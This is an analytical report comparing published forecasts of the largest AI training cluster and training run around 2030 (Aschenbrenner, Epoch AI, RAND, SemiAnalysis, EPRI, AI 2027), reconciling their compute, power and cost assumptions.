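# Forecasts of the largest AI training cluster and training run in 2030, compared

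## What a forecast of cluster size measures

AI developers train their largest models on clusters of many thousands of specialized chips, networked to work on one computation. Since mid-2024, several research groups, analysts and companies have published widely differing forecasts of how large the biggest such cluster will be by about 2030, usually in gigawatts (GW) of electricity. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts the largest training run of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 9 GW for the leading machine. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), gives about 100 GW. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW, according to Epoch AI.

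That factor of 25 comes partly from real disagreement about the future and partly from differences in what the forecasters count and how they convert computing into electricity. Anyone comparing the forecasts has to correct for those differences first to see how much real disagreement remains.

### Run, cluster, fleet, total

A training run is the computation that produces one model. It has a start, an end and a total amount of arithmetic. A training cluster is the set of networked chips used for one run, at one site or several. A company's fleet is all the AI chips it uses, rented or owned, for training, experiments and serving customers. The broadest category is the total AI capacity of a country or the world.

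OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024 shows how much a single cluster can differ in size from a company's whole fleet. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that OpenAI had access to a single cluster of about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's chip and then the industry's standard. Dean's estimate of OpenAI's training that year is consistent with a four-month run on 100,000 H100s, plus two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number of chips, so a cluster can host several runs in a year. Dean put the whole fleet at the equivalent of 460,000 H100s by December. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives 386,000 for the same date, and OpenAI disclosed 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Dean estimated the world's total at 8.5 million H100-equivalents, while the think tank RAND estimated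 10.7 GW, as EPRI reports. EPRI assumes that about half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States.

| Around the end of 2024 | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest cluster | 100,000 | about 0.15 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet | 386,000 to 460,000 | 0.6 GW |
| All AI chips in the United States | no estimate | about 5 GW |
| All AI chips in the world | 8.5 million | about 10.7 GW |

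From top to bottom, the power grows about seventyfold, by this report's calculation. The spread for 2030 is similar. EPRI considers more than 100 GW plausible for all AI in the world by then, and Situational Awareness gives that figure for a single cluster. Aschenbrenner's estimate for all AI in 2030 equals all current US electricity production, about five times the power of the cluster.

Some forecasters start from the world's total stock of AI chips and estimate the share that one run can use. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI assumed that the company with the most AI capacity holds 33 percent of the total and can put 80 percent of that into one run, or 26 percent of the total. Dean gives the leading company of late 2027 about 18 percent of the world's chips and assumes it uses 20 percent of those for training, or 3.6 percent of the total (calculated here).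 With the same world stock, the two forecasts would differ sevenfold on the size of the largest run.

### Counting computation

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The computation used in a training run is given as a total in FLOP, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. Training totals are so large that forecasters write them with exponents. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Many forecasts also use orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten.

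An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing speed of one H100, about 1e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. The unit lets forecasters add up chips of different makes and generations. An H100 is twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI now converts other chips by their 8-bit speed. Chips that gain less from the switch to 8-bit count as fewer H100e this way than they would by their 16-bit speed. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that a planned Amazon cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips would equal 66,000 H100e if the chip's rated speed was for 16-bit numbers, or 33,000 if it was for 8-bit.

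No training run reaches the rated speed of its chips, because they wait for data, for one another and for repairs. The share they do achieve is the utilization, typically 30 to 40 percent. This gives the first of two identities on which nearly all the forecasts rest:

**training FLOP = H100e × 1e15 × utilization × seconds**

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a rated speed of 1e20 FLOP per second. At 35 percent utilization it achieves 3.5e19, so a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 3e26 FLOP, some fifteen times GPT-4's training compute. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 6e26 for the same chips, days and utilization because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

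The result can be compared with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. According to EPRI, xAI trained it with roughly 4e26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s over perhaps 120 days. If xAI used exactly 100,000 H100s, the identity implies a utilization of 39 percent (calculated here), at the upper end of the usual range.

### Counting electricity

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but running one in a data center takes more power. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), also for SemiAnalysis, adds up the additional power for Nvidia's standard eight-chip server. Processors, memory and network cards bring the total to 1,275 watts per chip. Storage, management servers and the switches that connect the cluster bring it to 1,389 watts.

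That last number is critical IT power, the power available to servers and networking only. Adding cooling and distribution losses gives peak facility power, the most that the data center can draw. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of total power to IT power. Patel and colleagues report that most new AI data centers aim for less than 1.3 and that Google claims less than 1.1 for some of its own. At ratios of 1.1 to 1.3, an H100 needs between 1,530 and 1,810 watts of facility power (calculated here).

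The forecasters' own figures vary more widely than this. EPRI uses about 1,500 watts per H100e, Epoch AI used 1,700 in 2024, and Dean uses 1,000. Aschenbrenner cites SemiAnalysis' 1,400 but works with 1,000, partly to keep the numbers round and partly because he expects later chips to use somewhat less power. The same amount of computing, 100 million H100e, therefore needs 100 GW at the lowest of these values and 170 GW at the highest (calculated here).

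At 1,500 watts each, the 100,000 H100s in the example need 150 megawatts (MW). This figure is common in the literature under both definitions. Patel and Nishball give about 150 MW as the critical IT power of such a cluster, while EPRI gives around 150 MW as the peak power, including cooling, of xAI's Memphis data center with 100,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball also estimate that the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year. That averages 181 MW (calculated here), so it must include more than the IT equipment. The 150 MW figure is best treated as accurate to within about 20 percent.

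The 99 AI data center sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of critical IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. SemiAnalysis usually counts critical IT power and EPRI usually counts facility power, so a gigawatt in a SemiAnalysis forecast represents up to a third more equipment than a gigawatt in an EPRI forecast. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. This percentage has little to do with the chips' utilization, the share of their maximum speed that they achieve, which is 30 to 40 percent. A chip that waits for data much of the time still draws most of its power. EPRI expects that better utilization would hardly change a cluster's peak demand, but it would change how many chips a run needs.

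Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100), at 1,018,696 H100e and 824 MW of critical IT power. That is 809 watts per H100e, compared with 1,389 for actual H100s on the same definition (calculated here). Dean expects the average chip made in 2027 to need 550 watts of data center power per H100e. By Dean's figures, a gigawatt runs 1 million H100e of 2024 hardware or 1.8 million of 2027 hardware (calculated here). A forecast in gigawatts therefore gives little information about computing unless the reader knows which year's chips it is based on.

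### From growth in computing to growth in power

Most forecasters know the growth of training computation better than the growth of power, since developers and researchers have published estimates of the former for many years. To get from one to the other they use a second identity, which EPRI states outright:

**power growth = compute growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth)**

A training run's total computation is its power multiplied by the computing speed per watt and the run's length. Longer runs and more efficient chips can therefore supply some of the growth in computation, and the rest has to come from more power. In EPRI's illustration, computation grows 4 times a year, duration 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, so power has to grow 2.27 times. Utilization doesn't affect this result if it stays constant, and EPRI found no clear trend in it.

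Small differences in these rates compound. If two forecasters agree on computation and duration, but one expects efficiency to improve by 30 percent a year and the other by 50 percent, their power figures will differ by a factor of about two after five years (calculated here).

The identity is always true as arithmetic, but it is less reliable for prediction because the terms on the right can move together, as EPRI acknowledges. If companies stop lengthening training runs, power will grow faster only if they build bigger clusters to keep computation on trend, and they may instead accept slower growth in computation. Efficiency raises the same problem. In the formula, more efficient chips reduce power use, but Aschenbrenner expects that after an unexpected breakthrough in efficiency, companies would use the same power and get more computation. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether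 developers are limited by power or by something else, such as money or training data.

### Four kinds of forecast

A trend extrapolation takes the growth rate of past clusters or runs and continues it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and EPRI's paper do this with large datasets, while Aschenbrenner does a rough calculation, adding half an order of magnitude a year starting from GPT-4's cluster. The trend has held through several upheavals in AI, which favors the method, but extrapolation does not check whether the necessary chips and power plants can be built in time. EPRI does not model those limits in detail and is unsure whether a 10 GW run is feasible by 2030.

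Supply models start from how much can be built. Dean estimates how fast manufacturers can expand chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues combine expected chip shipments with a survey of more than 3,500 North American data centers, including those under construction. Epoch AI's August 2024 study estimates how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data would permit, without settling whether anyone will pay for it, so its estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

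In a scenario, the numbers depend on assumptions about earlier events. Dean says the estimates of chip production and of who gets the chips are largely independent of *AI 2027*, but the estimates of how the leading company uses its chips depend on the very rapid AI progress that the scenario describes. A reader who doubts that progress can still use the estimates of production and distribution.

A company may also state what it will need. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that training a frontier model would take a 5 GW cluster by 2027. Such a statement draws on plans outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's was also part of a case for government action, and EPRI noted that it came without a concrete plan for building the cluster.

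These are the forecasts under comparison, by date:

| Date | Forecast | Kind | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2024 | Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis | Supply model | Critical IT power, built up from sites and chip shipments |
| June 2024 | Situational Awareness | Trend extrapolation | Largest training cluster |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI | Supply model | Largest feasible training run |
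| January 2025 | RAND | Trend extrapolation | AI power demand |
| From March 2025 | Anthropic | Statement of need | Cluster for one frontier model |
| April 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Trend extrapolation | Leading AI supercomputer |
| April 2025 | Dean, for *AI 2027* | Supply model, then scenario | World stock, leading company's fleet and its training runs, to December 2027 |
| August 2025 | EPRI, with Epoch AI | Trend extrapolation | Peak facility power of the largest training run |

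## Situational Awareness: a trillion-dollar, 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calculates the 100 GW figure by starting with the size of the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and multiplying it by ten every two years until 2030.

| Year (approximate) | Growth since GPT-4 | H100e | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
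| 2024 | 1 OOM | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 2 OOMs | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 3 OOMs | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 4 OOMs | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20 percent of US electricity production |

The table begins in 2022 because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, a year. In the table, he applies all of that growth to the size of the cluster, in effect assuming that training runs won't get longer.

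### From GPT-4's cluster to 100 million chips

Only the 2022 row has its own derivation. Public estimates put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. An H100 is two to three times as fast as an A100, so the cluster comes to roughly 10,000 H100e.

Aschenbrenner estimates the cost of GPT-4's training cluster in two ways, and both give about $500 million. The first uses a rate of $1 per A100 per hour, at which 25,000 chips cost between $440 million and $660 million over two to three years (calculated here). The second prices the cluster as 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or $250 million. Chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, and the rest goes to power, the building, cooling, networking and maintenance staff. The commonly cited $100 million cost of training GPT-4 covers only rent for the months of the run. Aschenbrenner argues that nobody can rent one of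 the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that developers also need it for experiments, failed runs and other models.

The 10 MW figure comes from multiplying 10,000 H100e by 1 kW each, and it is probably too low. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, so 25,000 of them draw 10 MW before counting servers, switches or cooling. In the H100 figures that Aschenbrenner cites, this overhead doubles the total, so the actual cluster needed roughly 20 MW (calculated here).

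The later rows follow by multiplication. The 2024 row was right about the number of chips, but 100,000 H100s need closer to 150 MW than 100 MW. Aschenbrenner could cite plans and rumors for the next two rows. Amazon had bought a 1 GW data center campus next to a nuclear power plant. A 1 GW cluster with 1.4 million H100e was rumored in Kuwait, which works out to 714 watts per H100e (calculated here), well below the table's 1,000. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028.

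In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that last project meant 1 GW or 10 GW. Aschenbrenner didn't know, but he estimated that 10 GW would cost a couple of hundred billion dollars and thought the 10 GW cluster might come before 2028.

A 10 GW cluster running all year would use 87.6 terawatt-hours, a little less than Washington State uses. A 100 GW cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with annual US electricity production of about 4,250 terawatt-hours.

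### Cheaper chips that use as much power

From the first row to the last, computing speed and power both grow 10,000-fold, but cost grows only 2,000-fold, from $500 million to $1 trillion. The cost per H100e therefore falls from $50,000 to $10,000, while the power per H100e stays at 1 kW (calculated here).

Aschenbrenner's evidence that computing will get cheaper is modest. He expected Nvidia's B100 to give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, since it was in effect two H100s joined together and sold for less than twice the price. But he thought this was something of an exception, likely because Nvidia wanted to beat its competitors decisively. From the A100 to the H100, speed and price had both roughly doubled, so buyers got more computing per dollar only if they used 8-bit arithmetic. He saw less than a tenfold gain over the past decade in Epoch AI's data, and if anything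 he expected progress to slow. He then says that an improvement of something like 35 percent a year in computing per dollar would bring the 2030 cluster to $1 trillion.

These numbers don't quite fit together. A tenfold gain in a decade is 26 percent a year, so 35 percent would be faster than the past rate, which Aschenbrenner expects to slow. Eight years at 35 percent would also make computing eleven times cheaper instead of five, and the 2030 cluster would cost about $450 billion. His sum works if the improvement starts in 2024 or 2025, which is reasonable because an H100 cost roughly $25,000 when he was writing. At 26 percent a year from 2024, the cluster would cost $1.25 trillion. The discrepancy matters little because the column gives only orders of magnitude. All calculations in this paragraph are this report's own.

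The flat power figure matters more, and Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for expecting little improvement in efficiency. First, chip designers have gained efficiency by specializing their chips for AI and using less precise arithmetic. Once they reach the lowest usable precision, they will have to rely mostly on better manufacturing processes, which come slowly. Second, about half the power that an H100 needs in a data center goes to cooling, networking, storage and the like, which will still need power when the chips improve. But he says designers may trade some speed for efficiency as power gets scarce.

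Situational Awareness allows for gains in power efficiency only by rounding SemiAnalysis' 1,400 watts per H100 down to 1,000. It uses the rounded figure from 2022 on, so efficiency doesn't improve within the table. But if the estimate of 20 MW is right, GPT-4's A100s needed about 2 kW per H100e, so a single generation of chips had already improved efficiency substantially.

Aschenbrenner expects the 100 GW figure to stay the same even after a larger breakthrough in chip efficiency, but that would happen only if companies could afford the extra computing. If chips became twice as efficient but no cheaper per unit of computing, a 100 GW cluster would hold 200 million H100e and cost $2 trillion (calculated here).

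### What a trillion dollars buys

One objection to the table is that $1 trillion would buy far less than 100 GW. In 2024, a 150 MW cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $4 billion, or $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion would buy 37.5 GW, equivalent to seven or eight 5 GW data centers.

The disagreement comes down to how the price of a gigawatt will change, which depends on both kinds of progress:

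**cost per watt = computing per watt / computing per dollar**

The objection depends on a gigawatt of cluster capacity costing the same in 2030 as in 2024, which would be the case if computing per dollar and computing per watt improved equally fast. In Aschenbrenner's table, only computing per dollar improves, so the cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030 (calculated here).

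The price has not fallen so far. *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't* (Diamandis, 2026), a newsletter summarizing a conversation with the energy investor Ramez Naam, puts the cost of a 1 GW data center at roughly $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. At that price, $1 trillion buys 20 GW (calculated here). *Thoughts on the AI buildout* likewise puts the cost of 100 GW of data centers at many trillions of dollars. These figures are round and may not cover exactly the same equipment as the $4 billion. But for $1 trillion to buy 100 GW, the price would have to fall fivefold, to $10 billion per gigawatt, in about four years, and the chip market shows no sign of such a fall.

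Aschenbrenner's 100 GW figure clearly refers to one training cluster, though one could defend it as a total for several companies, including the data centers that serve customers.

The objection weakens his forecast of computing less. If efficiency improves by 26 percent a year from 2024, 37.5 GW will be enough for 100 million H100e in 2030 (calculated here). His forecasts of a trillion dollars and 100 million H100e could therefore be right even if 100 GW is too high.

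### Investment in all AI

A second table covers all AI worldwide, including chips used to serve customers, which Aschenbrenner expects to become a strong majority. He assumes total investment doubles every year, while the largest cluster grows about threefold.

| Year (approximate) | Annual investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Chips, as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
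|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1 to 2 percent | 5 to 10 percent |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5 percent | 25 percent |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100 percent | 400 percent |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The electricity column is only meant to give a sense of scale, since many of the data centers would be outside the United States.

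Spending on the largest cluster grows faster than total investment, so its share of the total rises. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at $50,000 each would have taken about 3 percent of the year's investment in 2024, and the trillion-dollar cluster would take 12.5 percent in 2030 (both calculated here). Aschenbrenner attributes the increase to consolidation, as he expects the field to narrow from many companies with large clusters to a few leading developers.

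The two tables are somewhat inconsistent on prices. In the second, $2 trillion buys about 100 million H100e in 2028, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2030 cluster would cost $2 trillion, so the price per H100e would have to halve between 2028 and 2030 for the cluster to cost $1 trillion (calculated here).

Aschenbrenner supported his figures with a forecast from the chipmaker AMD, which expected a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. He took this to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending, close to his own numbers. Spending has since kept up with his table. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites an estimate of $800 billion a year in data center spending, above the table's $500 billion for 2026. AMD's forecasts give weaker support to the table's last row, for 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of how his predictions have fared, reports that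 AMD now forecasts a $1 trillion market by 2030. The same ratio of total spending to chip sales would give about $1.75 trillion of total spending (calculated here), less than a quarter of his $8 trillion.

### Who would pay

Aschenbrenner spends much of the chapter arguing that companies could pay for such clusters and build them. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion a year between August 2023 and February 2024. At that pace, it would reach $10 billion by early 2025, and a large technology company would have $100 billion of yearly AI revenue around the middle of 2026. To show that this is possible, he imagines a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year (calculated here). He admits that companies may be slow to adopt AI that needs a lot of work to fit into their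 routines.

Once revenue reaches $100 billion, Aschenbrenner expects each big technology company to invest hundreds of billions. His case for investment beyond that depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly an AI that can replace a remote office worker. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a fraction of their work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. If it didn't, he thinks governments might fund the cluster for national security.

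He also compares the $1 trillion a year that he expected by 2027 with earlier investments. It would be about 3 percent of US GDP, which is very large but has precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year today. British railway companies invested about 40 percent of a year's GDP in the 1840s, which for the United States would mean $11 trillion over a decade. In the Second World War, the US government borrowed over 60 percent of GDP.

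These comparisons work less well for the $8 trillion of annual investment forecast for 2030. That is 29 percent of US GDP (calculated here from the GDP figure he uses for the railways), although the money would come from all over the world. The nearest precedents he gives are wartime borrowing and China, which has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades, but across its whole economy. In a footnote he says that investment of over $10 trillion a year would start to be plausible if AGI sped up economic growth. So the last row of the second table largely presupposes AGI, while a single $1 trillion cluster might not.

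### Gas wells and chip factories

Aschenbrenner considered electricity the tightest constraint on supply. US generation had grown by only 5 percent in a decade, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produce 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for almost 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also generate electricity from waste heat.

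Aschenbrenner estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could finish in ten months, and the Marcellus field had 40 more rigs in 2019 than in 2024. But his own figures for well output and plant fuel use imply about 1,400 wells with combined-cycle plants and 2,400 with simple generators. Replacing the gas that the cluster burns would take about 20 new wells a month (calculated here), not the two he gives. Neither correction makes the drilling impossible, since 40 rigs could drill 2,400 wells in 20 months.

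The power plants are harder, as Aschenbrenner recognized. He estimated that they would cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW, and that a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build. The cost still looks manageable. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7 percent of a data center's cost, and suggests that technology companies could pay double for turbines to get them sooner.

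Aschenbrenner's construction time has proved too optimistic. The three largest manufacturers expect to sell around 100 GW of gas turbines in the next five years, according to the same article, so one cluster would take their entire output for that period. By 2026, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports, so a buyer who ordered now would receive them after 2030. The same review credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that power would become the main constraint and that data centers would turn to gas. Meta, for example, has ordered ten gas plants for its planned 7.5 GW Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

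Aschenbrenner blamed regulation and climate commitments for most of the difficulty. He wanted the US government to speed up permits and environmental reviews, and warned that companies would otherwise build their clusters in the Middle East. Those reforms might shorten the wait for permits and grid connections, but they wouldn't increase the supply of turbines.

He was less worried about chips. He estimated that TSMC could make about 250,000 of its two most advanced kinds of wafer (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, plus 150,000 of an older kind. At 35 H100s per wafer, the advanced ones alone would yield 105 million H100s a year (calculated here). His claim that a year of TSMC's output could already supply the trillion-dollar cluster, if TSMC supplied no other customers, rests on these estimates.

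To supply all AI in 2030, TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as in the previous five years. Aschenbrenner described dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and over $1 trillion in total including memory, packaging and other costs. By his numbers, one factory could make 42 million H100s a year, so a dozen would be enough for 500 million (calculated here). In the short term, he expected shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production more than the supply of the chips themselves. His main doubt was whether TSMC would try to expand that fast, since the company expected its AI business to grow by "only" 50 percent a year.

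### How firmly Aschenbrenner holds the forecast

Situational Awareness calls both tables "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations", and the first shows what happens if the trend continues. Aschenbrenner says that a trillion-dollar cluster could easily be 4.5 OOMs larger than GPT-4's instead of 4. At 1 kW per H100e, a 4.5-OOM cluster would need over 300 GW, or about two thirds of US electricity production (calculated here), so the power figures can't be off by as much as he allows for the computing figures.

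In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner was more confident about his forecast for 2028 than about his forecast for 2030. He said that 10 GW was already happening, while the trillion-dollar cluster would "take a bit more acceleration". His best guess is that a cluster of around 10 GW will be enough for AGI, and he writes in the chapter that $100 billion or less will pretty likely be enough. The trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), or for AGI if that proves harder than he expects.

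Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the 100 GW has to be in one place. In a footnote, he says that how far developers will be able to spread a training run over many sites is a key uncertainty, and that finding the power would be much easier with 100 locations than with one. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether all 100 GW would go into one physical data center, he talked about money and momentum.

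Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI companies and their suppliers, so he has a financial interest in the buildout. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that in a letter to the fund's investors dated November 24, 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. A stock analyst has posted the 167-page letter online. The most detailed summary, 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, was written in Chinese for the technology company Tencent's news site. It covers his views on chips, energy and the price of computing, but mentions no new figure for the largest cluster.

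The letter changes the argument about what limits growth. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about wells, turbines and factories that people would build. Now he expects AI to help design chips and plan factories from 2028, and robots to take over some data center construction. Until then he expects a severe shortage of computing capacity. He says researchers with AI can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because they lack the chips. According to 晓静, his fund's model has the price of computing rising by 2029 to $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, while the market expects $1.66. Prices could rise that far only if the world built much less computing capacity than AI companies wanted. A 100 GW cluster in 2030 would have to draw on that scarce supply, or on the robot-built expansion that he expects to end the shortage.

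## Epoch AI and RAND extrapolations, August 2024 to April 2025

Three studies published within ten months of Situational Awareness put the largest training run or machine of 2030 at 6 to 9 GW, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that the likely supply of power, chips and data would allow. RAND in January 2025 and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April extrapolated existing growth, regardless of whether the result could be built.

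The studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. Konstantin Pilz was the lead author of the second and third and helped with the first, and two Epoch AI researchers co-wrote the third.

### A training run of 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained with about 4e25 FLOP. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing 4.1 times a year, and six more years at that rate would bring it to 2e29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the total for GPT-4, which itself took 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. The study then tested this simple extrapolation against possible limits.

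Meta used 16,000 H100s, which need 27 MW at 1,700 watts each. If nothing else changed, a run 5,000 times larger would need about 136 GW (calculated here), even more than Aschenbrenner's cluster. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce this by a factor of 4, since efficiency had improved 1.28 times a year since 2010. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would save another factor of 2, and longer training runs a factor of 3:

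**27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW**

Epoch AI expected training runs to become about three times as long. Llama's training took 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about 216. If it took only 72 days, the same computation would need 17 GW (both figures for 2030 are calculated here). Epoch AI based the increase on past models, whose runs had grown 20 percent longer each year, but doubted that runs would ever exceed a year, because developers would rather start again with better methods. The reduction in power from switching to 8-bit arithmetic is available only once, and Epoch AI did not count on a further move to 4-bit.

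### One campus or many

Whether 6 GW is available depends on whether it has to be in one place. Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It based the low end on Amazon's nuclear-powered campus and the high end on press reports that the Microsoft and OpenAI project might need 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. The US had built only two power plants of more than 3 GW since 2000. Local grids can also supply only so much power. All of Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, had 5 GW of data center capacity and might reach 10 GW by 2030.

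A 5 GW campus could just about complete the 2e29 FLOP run, but it would take more than 300 days, longer than the two to nine months that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in the study. In 100 days, the campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

The central estimate for a training run spread over several sites is 8 GW. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity, and at 15 percent growth a year they would have 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. The company with the most capacity could use 26 percent of the 30 GW for one run.

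Because AI gets whatever the other uses leave over, small changes in the growth rate make a large difference. At 10 percent growth the largest run would get about 3 GW, and at 20 percent about 16 GW (calculated here). Epoch AI's own range is 2 to 45 GW. The 26 percent is also uncertain, because it rests on Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips in early 2024 and on a rule of thumb that last year's training capacity is enough to serve this year's users. If training capacity grows fourfold each year, that rule leaves four fifths of the total for new models.

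Distributed training also needs fast connections, since the sites exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fiber loop joining the main US data center hubs. Each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than a 2e29 FLOP run needs. The cables would have to carry a lot of data, but laying more fiber would cost little compared with a cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

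### What chips and data allow

These are the study's 80 percent confidence intervals for each limit:

| Limit in 2030 | Supply | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delays between chips | not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 |

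Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory limiting growth. In the median case, one developer could use 100 million H100e for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster has the same number of H100e. With Epoch AI's fourfold gain in efficiency, that many H100e would need about 43 GW (calculated here), near the top of its range for distributed power. The two forecasts are therefore compatible on how many chips one company could gather, but differ much more on how much electricity it could get.

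Text alone would not provide enough data for a training run of 2e29 FLOP. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a run of around 8e28 FLOP. A 2e29 run would also need images and video, or data generated by AI models. Epoch AI left AI-generated data out of its estimate.

The study's power estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that nobody will build more capacity than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, although Epoch AI calculated that powering the chips in 2030 would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips themselves. A company that planned three to five years ahead might get far more than 8 GW. But the low end of the range for distributed power would allow only a tenth of the headline figure, so the analysis can't support a stronger conclusion than "likely feasible".

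### RAND's 327 gigawatts

RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, estimates power demand from the world's supply of AI chips. It projects that if chip production keeps growing exponentially, those chips will need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Figures for other years appear in documents that cite the report. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives about 21 GW for 2025. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) cites 117 GW for 2028 in support of its own estimate of US needs. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprints the report's key findings, including its estimates for a single training site.

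| Year | All AI worldwide | One training site |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 GW | no estimate |
| 2027 | 68 GW | no estimate |
| 2028 | 117 GW | up to 1 GW |
| 2030 | 327 GW | up to 8 GW |

In RAND's extrapolation, AI alone would need almost four times as much power capacity by 2030 as the 88 GW that all the world's data centers had in 2022. RAND estimated what the chips would demand without assuming that anyone could supply it. It warned that such growth could overwhelm existing infrastructure, and noted that a grid connection already took four to seven years in places like Virginia.

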